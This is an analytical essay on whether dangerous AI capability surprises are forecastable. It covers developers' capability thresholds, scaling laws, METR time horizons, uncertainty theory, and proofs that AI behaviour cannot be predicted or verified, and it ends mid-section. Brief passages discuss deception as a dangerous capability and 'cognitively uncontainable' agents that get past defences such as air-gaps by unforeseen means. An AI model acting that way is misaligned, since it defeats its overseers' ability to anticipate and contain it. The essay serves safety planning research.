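# Are some dangerous AI capability surprises impossible to forecast?

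## Dangerous capability forecasts and the surprises they face

Capability forecasting means predicting what an AI model will be able to do, how well and when. Companies and governments care most about dangerous capabilities, which could cause serious harm if people misused them or if the model acted against its developers' wishes. A language model's average error in predicting text falls along a curve that researchers can extend with some confidence, but particular abilities have often appeared earlier than anyone expected or in a form nobody had asked about. These surprises may occur because the field is young and its measurements are poor, in which case they should become rarer. But some researchers suspect that the way abilities arise makes part of the forecasting error permanent. If they are right, developers whose safety plans depend on advance warning will sometimes not get it.

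### Capabilities and thresholds

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning and building new AI systems. Most of these are matters of degree. A model that spots a bug in a student's program has some skill at cyber-offence, but not enough to justify restricting access to it. Developers therefore choose a level of each capability, called a capability threshold, at which they say stronger safeguards become necessary.

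OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

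Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few hundred specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

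Someone has to judge which test scores would mean that a model has crossed one of these thresholds, because none of them is defined as a score. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one.

### Why the warning has to come early

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical" it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release, so testing only the finished model would be too late. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before, after a few days of evaluations, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Staff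 were already working with the model when the company learned that the strictest rules might apply.

Safeguards also take time to build, and some mistakes are permanent. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) points out that if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) leak, whoever holds them may be able to strip out the protections. To leave a margin, which it calls a safety buffer, Google defines "alert thresholds" that should flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. In the framework's first version, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level.

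A buffer works only if someone can forecast how far abilities might move between two tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard hacking contest, between August and November 2025. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. Anthropic had faced the same difficulty a year earlier. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that its policy had called for a buffer wide enough to cover a sixfold scale-up, but that in October 2024 its techniques could not confidently predict how abilities would change over that range. It relied on rough predictions and judged the risk minimal, reasoning that abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

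Laws, as well as company policies, now depend on this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this type have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

### From computing power to a threshold

A quantitative forecast usually starts with computing power, because budgets and chip orders make it visible some way ahead. The forecaster estimates how much computation a future training run will use and asks what pretraining loss that will buy. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text; lower is better. The link between the two is a scaling law, a curve fitted to earlier models. In a common form it reads

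$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the computing power, $E$ a floor set by the randomness of the text itself, and $a$ and $b$ constants that researchers fit to data. With $b = 0.05$, for illustration, ten times the computing power removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe such curves as holding over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations.

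A low loss is not itself harmful, so the forecaster next converts loss into a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews attempts to extend scaling laws to task scores and finds these laws much noisier and less reliable than those for loss, though accuracy often does follow a simple curve in controlled settings. One reason is that training after the pretraining stage can change scores a great deal while the pretraining compute stays the same.

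Benchmarks also fill up: once models score near 100%, the test has nothing more to register. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with more headroom, the time horizon. Skilled people first do a set of tasks against the clock. METR then fits a curve for each model, giving the probability of success on a task that takes a human time $t$:

$p(t) = \dfrac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$

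Here $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is one half at $t = h$, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts this horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025. The chance of success can still differ widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

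Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can estimate when AI will reach a given horizon by counting doublings. Going from 2 hours to 32 takes four doublings, or sixteen months if each took four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty about human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date by almost five months at four months per doubling. Equal multiples also may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

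Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that results were becoming more sensitive to analysts' choices as models outgrew the task set. Correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its current tasks. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were still reporting fast progress in abilities relevant to AI research, and growing difficulty in measuring that progress, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

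Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 selected systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the sample's closed models released in 2026 had a compute estimate. A trend line relating compute to time horizon therefore rests on seven points, and Costa warns that it cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, data or test procedures.

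The last step, from score to threshold, is largely judgement. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a horizon is better evidence about hacking than about biology. For biology, someone has to test whether a model helps people plan an attack. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a RAND Corporation trial in which groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising biological weapons plans, which the researchers then scored. The models did not seem to help. Designing and running the trial took almost a year from the release of GPT-4, the model tested. CSET doubts that anyone could easily find a smooth measure for predicting the scale at which models would start to help.

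### What a forecast can be about

A forecast can be wrong about the kind of ability that will appear, the date, or the size of the change. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a forecasting competition on benchmark scores for the following year. Entrants knew the tests and the date, but according to CSET they still dramatically underestimated some of the scores, which is an error about size. Failing to foresee a kind of ability is worse for safety planning, because nobody builds a test or a safeguard for an ability they haven't thought of.

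*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the dates when it is widely deployed and when it has measurable effects on society. An accurate forecast of economic effects can still be useless for security, because a dangerous model may matter long before many people use it.

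Forecasts can also either name a single date or score, or assign probabilities to different outcomes. In a 2023 survey, for example, AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that outperform humans at every task. (The equivalent date in a similar survey one year earlier was 2060.) A single-point forecast is wrong if the outcome differs from it, but when an event given a 10% chance happens, that one event is little evidence against the forecast, since one in ten such events should happen. A fair test of probability forecasts is calibration, which means checking over many forecasts whether events happen about as often as predicted. There may never be enough forecasts of rare and unprecedented dangers to run that test. Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and not optimise around a single estimate.

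### Where the argument came from

The idea that dangerous abilities might be impossible to forecast took shape in 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues, then at Anthropic, pointed out that loss improves smoothly with scale but specific abilities sometimes do not. Their best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) got under 1% of sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Its versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

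They explained how both facts can be true by comparing them to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. Any one task is a tiny fraction of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely changes. They said it was unclear when or why this happens.

The paper also discusses abilities that nobody has looked for. A language model accepts any input, so whole areas of competence can stay unknown until someone types the right request. As an example, the team asked language models to predict whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a use that the team opposed and that nobody had designed the models for. The team wrote that specific capabilities "can't be predicted ahead of time", but their evidence supports only a weaker claim, because it consists of jumps in a few harmless skills, seen in hindsight. Later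 critics have also argued that many such jumps result from how researchers score the tests.

Shevlane and colleagues brought the worry into safety policy a year later. Their main proposal was that before a large training run, developers should test earlier and smaller models, extrapolate to the planned one, and delay or pause if the signs are bad. But they listed reasons why this could fail. Some abilities emerge only at greater scale, and small models show no sign of them. Others go unnoticed in existing models. GPT-3 was many months old before researchers showed that prompting a model to reason in steps could raise its performance significantly. A model might also gain power from tools that do not exist when its developers test it. Elsewhere in the paper, they observed that the riskiest scenarios involve several dangerous capabilities together.

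### The argument for irreducible error

Neither paper sets out a formal argument that some error is permanent. Put together from their materials, it runs as follows.

1. Anyone who forecasts a dangerous ability must work from what exists at the time: planned computing power, loss curves, the scores of earlier models and the techniques then known.
2. The part of this evidence that extrapolates best, the scaling law for loss, describes an average and leaves open which particular abilities a model will have.
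3. Some dangerous abilities arrive by routes that leave little or no trace in the evidence beforehand.
4. For at least some of them, the same evidence fits the ability arriving soon, arriving late or never arriving, so that even a perfect reasoner could not tell which.
5. No further observation or experiment open to the forecaster before the event would settle the matter.
6. Therefore part of the error in forecasting dangerous abilities can never be removed.

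Premise 3 has three main routes behind it:

- **Abrupt jumps:** an ability stays near zero as models grow and then rises steeply, so the scores of smaller models offer no slope to extend.
- **Later techniques:** after a model's release, someone finds a way of prompting it, equipping it or training it further that unlocks an ability the original tests missed.
- **Combined skills:** several abilities, each too weak to be dangerous alone, turn out to be enough for a harmful task when a model uses them together.

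The word "never" in the conclusion depends on premise 5. A critic can agree that today's evidence leaves the question open but hold that finer scoring, more small trial runs or greater efforts to draw out hidden abilities would settle it. The critic thinks the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that further work could remove it, while a defender thinks some of it is aleatoric, meaning that it would remain even if everything knowable were known. They may also have different forecasters in mind, since an outsider working from published scores can run far fewer experiments than a company that has the model.

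The conclusion is also true if there is even one real case. It is compatible with good forecasts of most abilities, or with a forecast that predicts the right kind of ability but the wrong month.

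## What it means for an error to be irreducible

Premise 5 of the argument is that no observation available to the forecaster would settle the matter in advance. Whether this is true depends on where the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty falls, which in turn depends on what the forecaster measures and which experiments they can run.

### Chance and ignorance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the division with a coin and a foreign word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" as someone watching a coin toss is about how it will land. Both would give each answer a probability of one half. A dictionary can settle what the word means, but even the best model of the coin yields only probabilities. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric ("relating to chance"), and uncertainty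 about the word is epistemic ("relating to knowledge").

Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric can depend on what the model includes. Suppose a player draws one die from a bag of fair and loaded dice. A few hundred rolls will show which type it is, so uncertainty about the type is epistemic. If the die is fair, the player still gives each face a probability of one sixth on the next roll, and further rolls won't improve on that. In the player's model, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. But Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that a die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic detail. It is therefore random only relative to a model that omits the detail. If the player had a good enough high-speed camera to record how the die leaves the hand, and a good enough computer to predict how it lands, the uncertainty about the next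 face would become epistemic too.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) build this dependence into their definitions for engineers. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if the modeller sees none. In a passage that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, they add that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

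Haußmann and colleagues make one exception, for quantum events. In standard quantum mechanics, the moment an atom decays is random by physical law, and no richer model could predict it. A training run is more like the die. It is a computation, and much of its randomness comes from a seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer could record that number.

There are also two ways to learn more about the die. Rolling it again adds samples, while the camera adds features, which are further measurements of each roll. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two types of uncertainty, gives the general rule that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For a capability forecaster, more samples would be scores from more AI models, and more features would be facts about each one, such as what data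 it learned from. But a forecasting model that uses more features needs more data to fit. That requirement is hard to meet when, as in Costa's audit, only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

A forecaster can easily mistake error caused by a poor model for chance. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) trained small neural networks to separate two classes of points divided by a curved boundary. Because they had set the true probabilities, they could measure how far each network was from the truth. With 20,000 training examples, networks with only one or two hidden units (the internal elements that let a network bend its boundary) remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have reduced this excess uncertainty, and error that more data cannot reduce is usually classed as noise. Yet the excess disappeared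 when the team added more hidden units.

They also found that a flexible network trained on few examples was overconfident, and that more data made its predictions more accurate and less certain. Narrow error bars therefore don't prove that a forecaster is well informed, and a forecaster whose error bars widen after new evidence may have improved.

### When more of the same data cannot help

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a forecaster remains ignorant no matter how much data they receive. A fair coin toss first sets a hidden bit $J$ to 0 or 1. The world has two regions. In region 0, every observation is a fresh fair coin flip, whatever the value of $J$. In region 1, every observation equals $J$. The forecaster receives data only from region 0 and must predict an observation in region 1.

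Bayes' rule gives the odds on the hidden bit after the forecaster has seen data $D$:

$\dfrac{P(J=1 \mid D)}{P(J=0 \mid D)} = \dfrac{P(D \mid J=1)}{P(D \mid J=0)} \times \dfrac{P(J=1)}{P(J=0)}$

Any particular sequence of $n$ flips in region 0 has probability $2^{-n}$ under either value of $J$. The first ratio on the right is therefore 1. The prior odds are also 1, so the forecaster still assigns 50% to each value of $J$ after a million observations from region 0. A single observation from region 1 reveals $J$.

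This case doesn't fit the usual two categories. The uncertainty can't be aleatoric, since anyone who knew $J$ would have none. But machine-learning researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with more training data, and here none of it does. Young concludes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without naming an acquisition class, the set of ways in which the forecaster may gather further observations. Uncertainty then has three parts:

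- **Aleatoric:** it remains even for someone who knows the hidden fact.
- **Sample-reducible:** it shrinks with more data from the same source.
- **Mechanism-reducible:** it shrinks only if the forecaster gathers data in a different way.

Suppose that, in a noisier version of the construction, an observation in region 1 matches $J$ only 90% of the time. The forecaster starts with one bit of uncertainty, of which about 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 are mechanism-reducible. Data from region 0 don't reduce this uncertainty, but ten observations from region 1 bring the mechanism-reducible part below 0.01 bits.

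Real sources of data are rarely so cleanly separated. If even a small share of the ordinary data comes from region 1, the forecaster will eventually learn $J$, but this can take a long time because the number of observations needed is inversely proportional to that share. If one observation in a thousand comes from region 1, with the same 10% noise, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 780 observations.

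More data from the familiar region can even make matters worse. Young proves that an observation $Z$ reduces epistemic uncertainty about a target $Y$ by

$I(J; Z \mid D) - I(J; Z \mid Y, D)$

where $I(J;Z \mid D)$ is the information that $Z$ carries about the hidden fact, given the data so far, and the subtracted term is the information it would carry if the forecaster already knew the answer. In the familiar region the first term is zero, so the difference can't be positive. Young checked this on smooth curves, with two candidate explanations that agreed over the observed range and differed beyond it. Going from 2 data points to 32 raised the epistemic uncertainty by about a quarter.

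Forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Young measured how much predictions differed within groups of eight networks trained on the noisy construction, a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. With training, the disagreement fell to about a thousandth of the true epistemic uncertainty, because every network converged on the same hedged answer. People who fit curves to the same published scores might agree for a similar reason.

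In capability forecasting, region 0 could be the scores of today's models and region 1 the behaviour of a much larger one. Young proves that such a trap is possible, but not that it arises when forecasting dangerous capabilities. The construction assumes that region 0 data carry no information about the hidden bit, whereas small models might show faint signs of an ability that a better test could detect. Young's forecaster escapes the trap by observing region 1 directly. For a developer, that might mean building the dangerous model, and by then it is too late for a warning. Premise 5 needs a case in which no informative observation is available in time.

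Young anticipates the objection that hardly anyone means the textbook definition literally, and that "reducible" just means reducible by some data. In that case, researchers need to say which data, and Young notes that many automated systems still respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same kind. Others blame the vocabulary. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two terms cannot cover everything researchers use them for, such as how uncertain a prediction is, how much new data would help, how accurate the prediction is and how noisy the data are. Sale and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Alamri and colleagues, defend the distinction and reply that the terms work well when used relative to a stated setup. Both positions imply that a forecaster should state what is allowed to change, whether that is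 the quantity of data, the type of measurement or the model.

### An ability due in month 6 or month 18

Suppose a dangerous ability will arrive around month 6 if a certain design works in large models, and around month 18 if it doesn't. Nobody knows which, and the two are equally likely. Even with the design fact settled, the date varies from one training run to another with a standard deviation of one month. Let $T$ be the month of arrival and $F$ the design fact. The law of total variance, which Haußmann and colleagues use to separate the two types of uncertainty, gives

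$\operatorname{Var}(T) = \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[T \mid F]) + \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid F)] = 36 + 1 = 37$

The average date is month 12 and each possibility lies six months from it, which contributes $6^2 = 36$ to the variance. The remaining 1 comes from scatter between runs. An experiment that reveals the design fact removes 36 of the 37, or 97% of the variance, and reduces the standard deviation from about 6.1 months to 1 month.

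Even if the experiment gives the right answer only 90% of the time, it removes 62% of the variance, leaving an expected variance of $12^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 1$, or about 14. But if no earlier model used the design, extending the curve of past scores might not reduce the variance at all, because that curve would look the same whichever date is correct.

Month 12 is the best single guess if the penalty is the square of the error, though the ability will almost certainly not arrive in that month. A forecaster who publishes only that date omits the most useful part of what they know. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the decision and the penalties for error, and that variance suits only squared penalties. A developer that must have safeguards ready in time faces very different penalties. Without the experiment, it might prepare for month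 4, to leave a margin before the earlier date. If the experiment showed that the later date was correct, the developer could wait until month 16. That would save twelve months of early precautions half the time, or six months on average.

Experts disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty this forecaster has. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) discuss a learner who has ruled out all but two extreme possibilities. A measure based on how far apart the remaining possibilities are puts the learner's epistemic uncertainty at the maximum, because the two give opposite answers. A measure based on how many possibilities remain puts it near zero. The first measure matters more for safety planning, because the forecaster's two possible dates require different preparations.

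Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a practitioner who calls an error aleatoric may miss chances to reduce it with better models or more data. They report experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means that both estimates put all cases in the same order. An estimate labelled "aleatoric" is therefore weak evidence that the error is permanent. Even the one-month scatter in the example might shrink if the developer could watch a run as it progressed.

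Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give another reason to separate the reducible and irreducible parts of an error: shared ignorance makes events correlated. Suppose two dangerous abilities each have a 50% chance of arriving early. If their dates are independent, the chance that both arrive early is 25%. If the same unknown design fact determines both dates, the chance is 50%. A forecaster who treats the dates as independent when they share an unknown cause will underestimate the chance of several surprises at once, which is when safeguards would be under the most strain.

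### Four grades of "unforecastable"

People who call a capability surprise unforecastable may be making any of four claims, and these need very different evidence.

| Grade | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No information could ever help | Any fact, however hard to obtain, that would improve the forecast |
| 2 | Nothing knowable before training helps | A small trial run, or other evidence from before training, that improves the forecast |
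| 3 | Public trend data do not help | Published scores, dates or compute figures that improve the forecast |
| 4 | Nobody can give an exact date, though a calibrated probability is possible | A method that reliably gives the exact date |

Radioactive decay meets Grade 1, but the month-6-or-18 example doesn't, because knowing the design fact would help a lot. It is hard to argue that any ability that appears during training meets Grade 1, since someone with the code, the data, the random seed and enough computing power could run the same computation and see the result. A defender could reply that this amounts to training the model, and that a forecast has to arrive sooner.

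In response to that reply, Grade 2 limits the forecaster to what anyone could learn before the run begins. The example reaches Grade 2 only if no trial on a smaller model gives evidence about whether the design works in a large one. This grade is the closest to premise 5, but the cut-off has to be later for abilities that people unlock after release. For those abilities, the forecaster may study the finished model, and the missing fact may be an idea that nobody has had yet. The philosopher Karl Popper thought such ideas were impossible to predict scientifically.

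If the developer can run the experiment but outsiders see only published scores, the example is at Grade 3. The error is then permanent for outsiders unless the developer shares its result. This limit comes from their lack of access, so a disclosure rule could change it.

Grade 4 holds for almost everything people forecast, including rain. In the example, a forecaster who gives each date a 50% chance can be perfectly calibrated over many similar cases, and so can one who has run the experiment and names the right date to within a month or two. Young makes the general point that a forecaster with irreducible ignorance still passes every calibration check. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has used all the available evidence, and a correct 50% forecast may leave a planner unsure which date to prepare for.

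Grade 1 implies Grade 2, and Grade 2 implies Grade 3, provided the public data predate the training run. The reverse doesn't hold. When an extrapolation from published benchmarks fails, the failure is some evidence for Grade 3 but very little evidence of what a well-chosen experiment inside the company would have found. One forecast can also contain errors of different grades. In the example, the 36 units due to the design fact might be at Grade 3 while the single unit due to run-to-run scatter is at Grade 2.

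### Outcomes missing from the list

All four grades assume that the forecaster knows what might happen. The example has two possible dates for one ability, and the only question is which date is right. But a forecaster may be unable to assign probabilities, or even to list the possibilities. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that in decision theory, "risk" means that the outcomes and their probabilities are known, as with idealised dice, while "uncertainty" means that the probabilities are unknown or too imprecise. Economists call the second case Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921, and policy analysts call it deep uncertainty.

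Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, focuses on possibilities that an analyst has left out. Error bars cover only the variables and outcomes in the model, so an omitted possibility doesn't widen them. Fauriat illustrates this with an old example from philosophy. A farmer feeds a turkey every morning, and each day the turkey grows more confident that it will be fed the next. Its confidence is highest on the morning before the holiday, when the farmer kills it, and it could not have predicted this from the feeding record.

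The farmer, however, knew the date all along. The turkey's error was permanent only for someone who had nothing but the feeding record, so it is closer to Grade 3 than to Grade 1. Fauriat accepts that new possibilities can enter an analysis from outside, through exploration or another person's viewpoint. He recommends exercises such as adversarial review and imagining in advance how a plan might fail. But he denies that any calculation within the original model can show what the model lacks.

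In the example, an outsider might find a way to unlock the ability in an existing model in month 2. The forecaster's list doesn't include this possibility, so the variance of 37 doesn't account for it. In a similar problem described by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, repeated tosses can show whether a coin is biased, but they don't prepare anyone for a new rule that counts some tosses as "invalid". If unforeseen outcomes can occur, the forecaster may not even be able to estimate how uncertain they are.

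Forecasters can partly remedy this by reserving some probability for "something not on this list". A forecaster who sets aside 10% can check, over many forecasts, whether unlisted events happen about a tenth of the time. That could justify keeping money, staff and computing power available for surprises, if the rate of surprises stays fairly stable. It would not help planners choose which ability to test for or which safeguard to build.

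## Proofs that AI cannot be predicted or fully tested

Some researchers have tried to prove that no one can predict or fully test an advanced AI. Such a proof might establish premise 5, that no observation available in time would settle the matter, without studying particular abilities. The published arguments rely on the gap in intelligence between people and machines, on the theory of computation, or on how little of a model's behaviour a finite set of tests can cover.

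### Predicting an agent smarter than the predictor

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
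2. That person could then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is equally smart.
4. By definition, no person is as smart as a superintelligence, so the supposition is false.

At most, this rules out predicting every decision correctly. A forecaster who is right about 99 decisions in 100 causes no contradiction. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still beat random guessing, though he expects them to be most limited for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains.

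Step 3 is also doubtful. Someone with a chess program's code, a pencil and an enormous amount of time could work out its next move even if they could not play at its level. A defender could reply that this person is running the program by hand, which is too slow to count as a forecast. But then the argument depends on whether the move can be found faster than by running the program, rather than on the predictor's intelligence.

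Chess also shows how much a forecaster can know without predicting decisions. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, did not know which move it would make on each turn. They could predict only that it would try to win, and it won. Chess ratings make this kind of forecast numerical. If one player's rating is $d$ points above the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

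$E = \dfrac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$

A player rated 400 points higher should therefore take about 91% of the points. The formula contains no information about moves.

Capability thresholds are also about results. A forecaster can predict that a model will break into well-defended systems without knowing which flaws it will exploit. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on how intelligent agents oddly combine unpredictable actions with predictable outcomes.

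The comparison with chess is limited, however, because ratings come from games already played, whereas a capability forecaster wants to know the strength of a model that doesn't exist yet. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't address that problem either, because it assumes the machine's superior ability. It also applies only to systems smarter than any person, and a model could cross some thresholds, such as Anthropic's lower one for biological weapons, well before reaching that level.

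Unpredictable actions matter more when the forecaster, unlike a chess player, doesn't know all the possible moves. Yampolskiy describes an agent as strongly "cognitively uncontainable" if it can win by means that people did not imagine, could not have invented and would not understand if they glimpsed them. Someone who believes that a computer is secure because it has no network connection will predict that every attack on it fails. If a model finds another way in, the forecaster will have failed to predict the result as well as the action. Forecasters can miss a possibility in this way with any agent that searches where people don't, even one that is less intelligent than people overall.

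### Undecidable questions and finite training runs

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. To see why, suppose someone has written such a checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker outputs "stops", and stops if the checker outputs "loops". The checker is wrong about this program, so no perfect checker exists. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, and Yampolskiy cites it to support his view.

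*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks one even number after another and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has proved, is true. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, it passed every test of up to a million steps, but those results don't show whether it would perform the forbidden action later.

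Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the much broader claim that some questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable. In the proof, the agent uses its environment as the unlimited memory of a universal computer. But Azadi also includes a lemma that the behaviour of any less powerful type of machine is decidable.

A training run is less powerful than a Turing machine with unlimited time and memory, because it makes a fixed number of updates to a fixed number of parameters, stores each in a fixed number of bits and then stops. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives the general rule that questions about programs with limits on time and memory are decidable by exhaustive enumeration. A question such as "What will this model score on these 500 problems?" doesn't even require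 enumeration, since the developer can train the model, give it the problems and average the results. The undecidability of some properties of some programs therefore has no direct bearing on a finite run or an average score.

Several authors reply that finiteness is little help in practice. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that a machine with $n$ bits of memory has up to $2^n$ states, far too many to check when $n$ is in the billions. That is a serious obstacle to proving that a system will never do something, but a forecaster who wants to predict a score needs to know only the result of one run. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds that although safety is decidable for any one finite system, certifying that a property holds across all possible finite systems is undecidable. Forecasters, however, usually ask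 only about the next model or two.

AI agents are a harder case because they can write and run programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent with unlimited resources will ever run a dangerous program. The question becomes decidable if the agent's context (the record it works from), the values it stores and its tools' running time are all limited, and if there is a way to check whether a program is on the list of dangerous ones. Even then, the problem can be PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that computers can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and solving it may take an astronomical amount of time.

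For a tester who can only observe what the agent does, Franco and Gershenson calculate the cost. Suppose that the context holds $L$ entries and each entry can take $k$ values. To be right about every possible agent, the tester may have to examine

$k^L + L - 1$

contexts. With ten entries of ten possible values each, that is already just over 10 billion. The proof uses an agent that works through every possible context before repeating one. If the tester skips any of them, the agent could be dangerous in exactly that context.

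These results are about worst cases. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, defends this focus because the hardest case shows the minimum resources needed to solve a problem fully, and leaves average cases to future work. Pérez-Acle studied both worst and average cases. He proved that a time limit makes every safety question decidable, but that an always-correct checker must run for about the whole limit on some programs. His hard case uses Turing's trick of a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

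Pérez-Acle then tested 2.2 million randomly generated programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A 16-step test missed 2.9%, a 32-step test missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". The experiment shows that a theorem about the worst program can be a poor guide to most programs. But AI models are not random programs, and he warns that the experiment does not estimate how deployed agents behave.

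### Whether a computation has a shortcut

To forecast what a model can do, a developer has to find out before training it. Computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, is therefore the more relevant idea. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps faster than working through every step. If training were irreducible in every respect that matters, nothing that takes less computation than the full run would reveal its result. That would be close to the claim that nothing knowable before training helps forecast the result.

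In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how much irreducibility limits prediction. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some produce patterns that look random.

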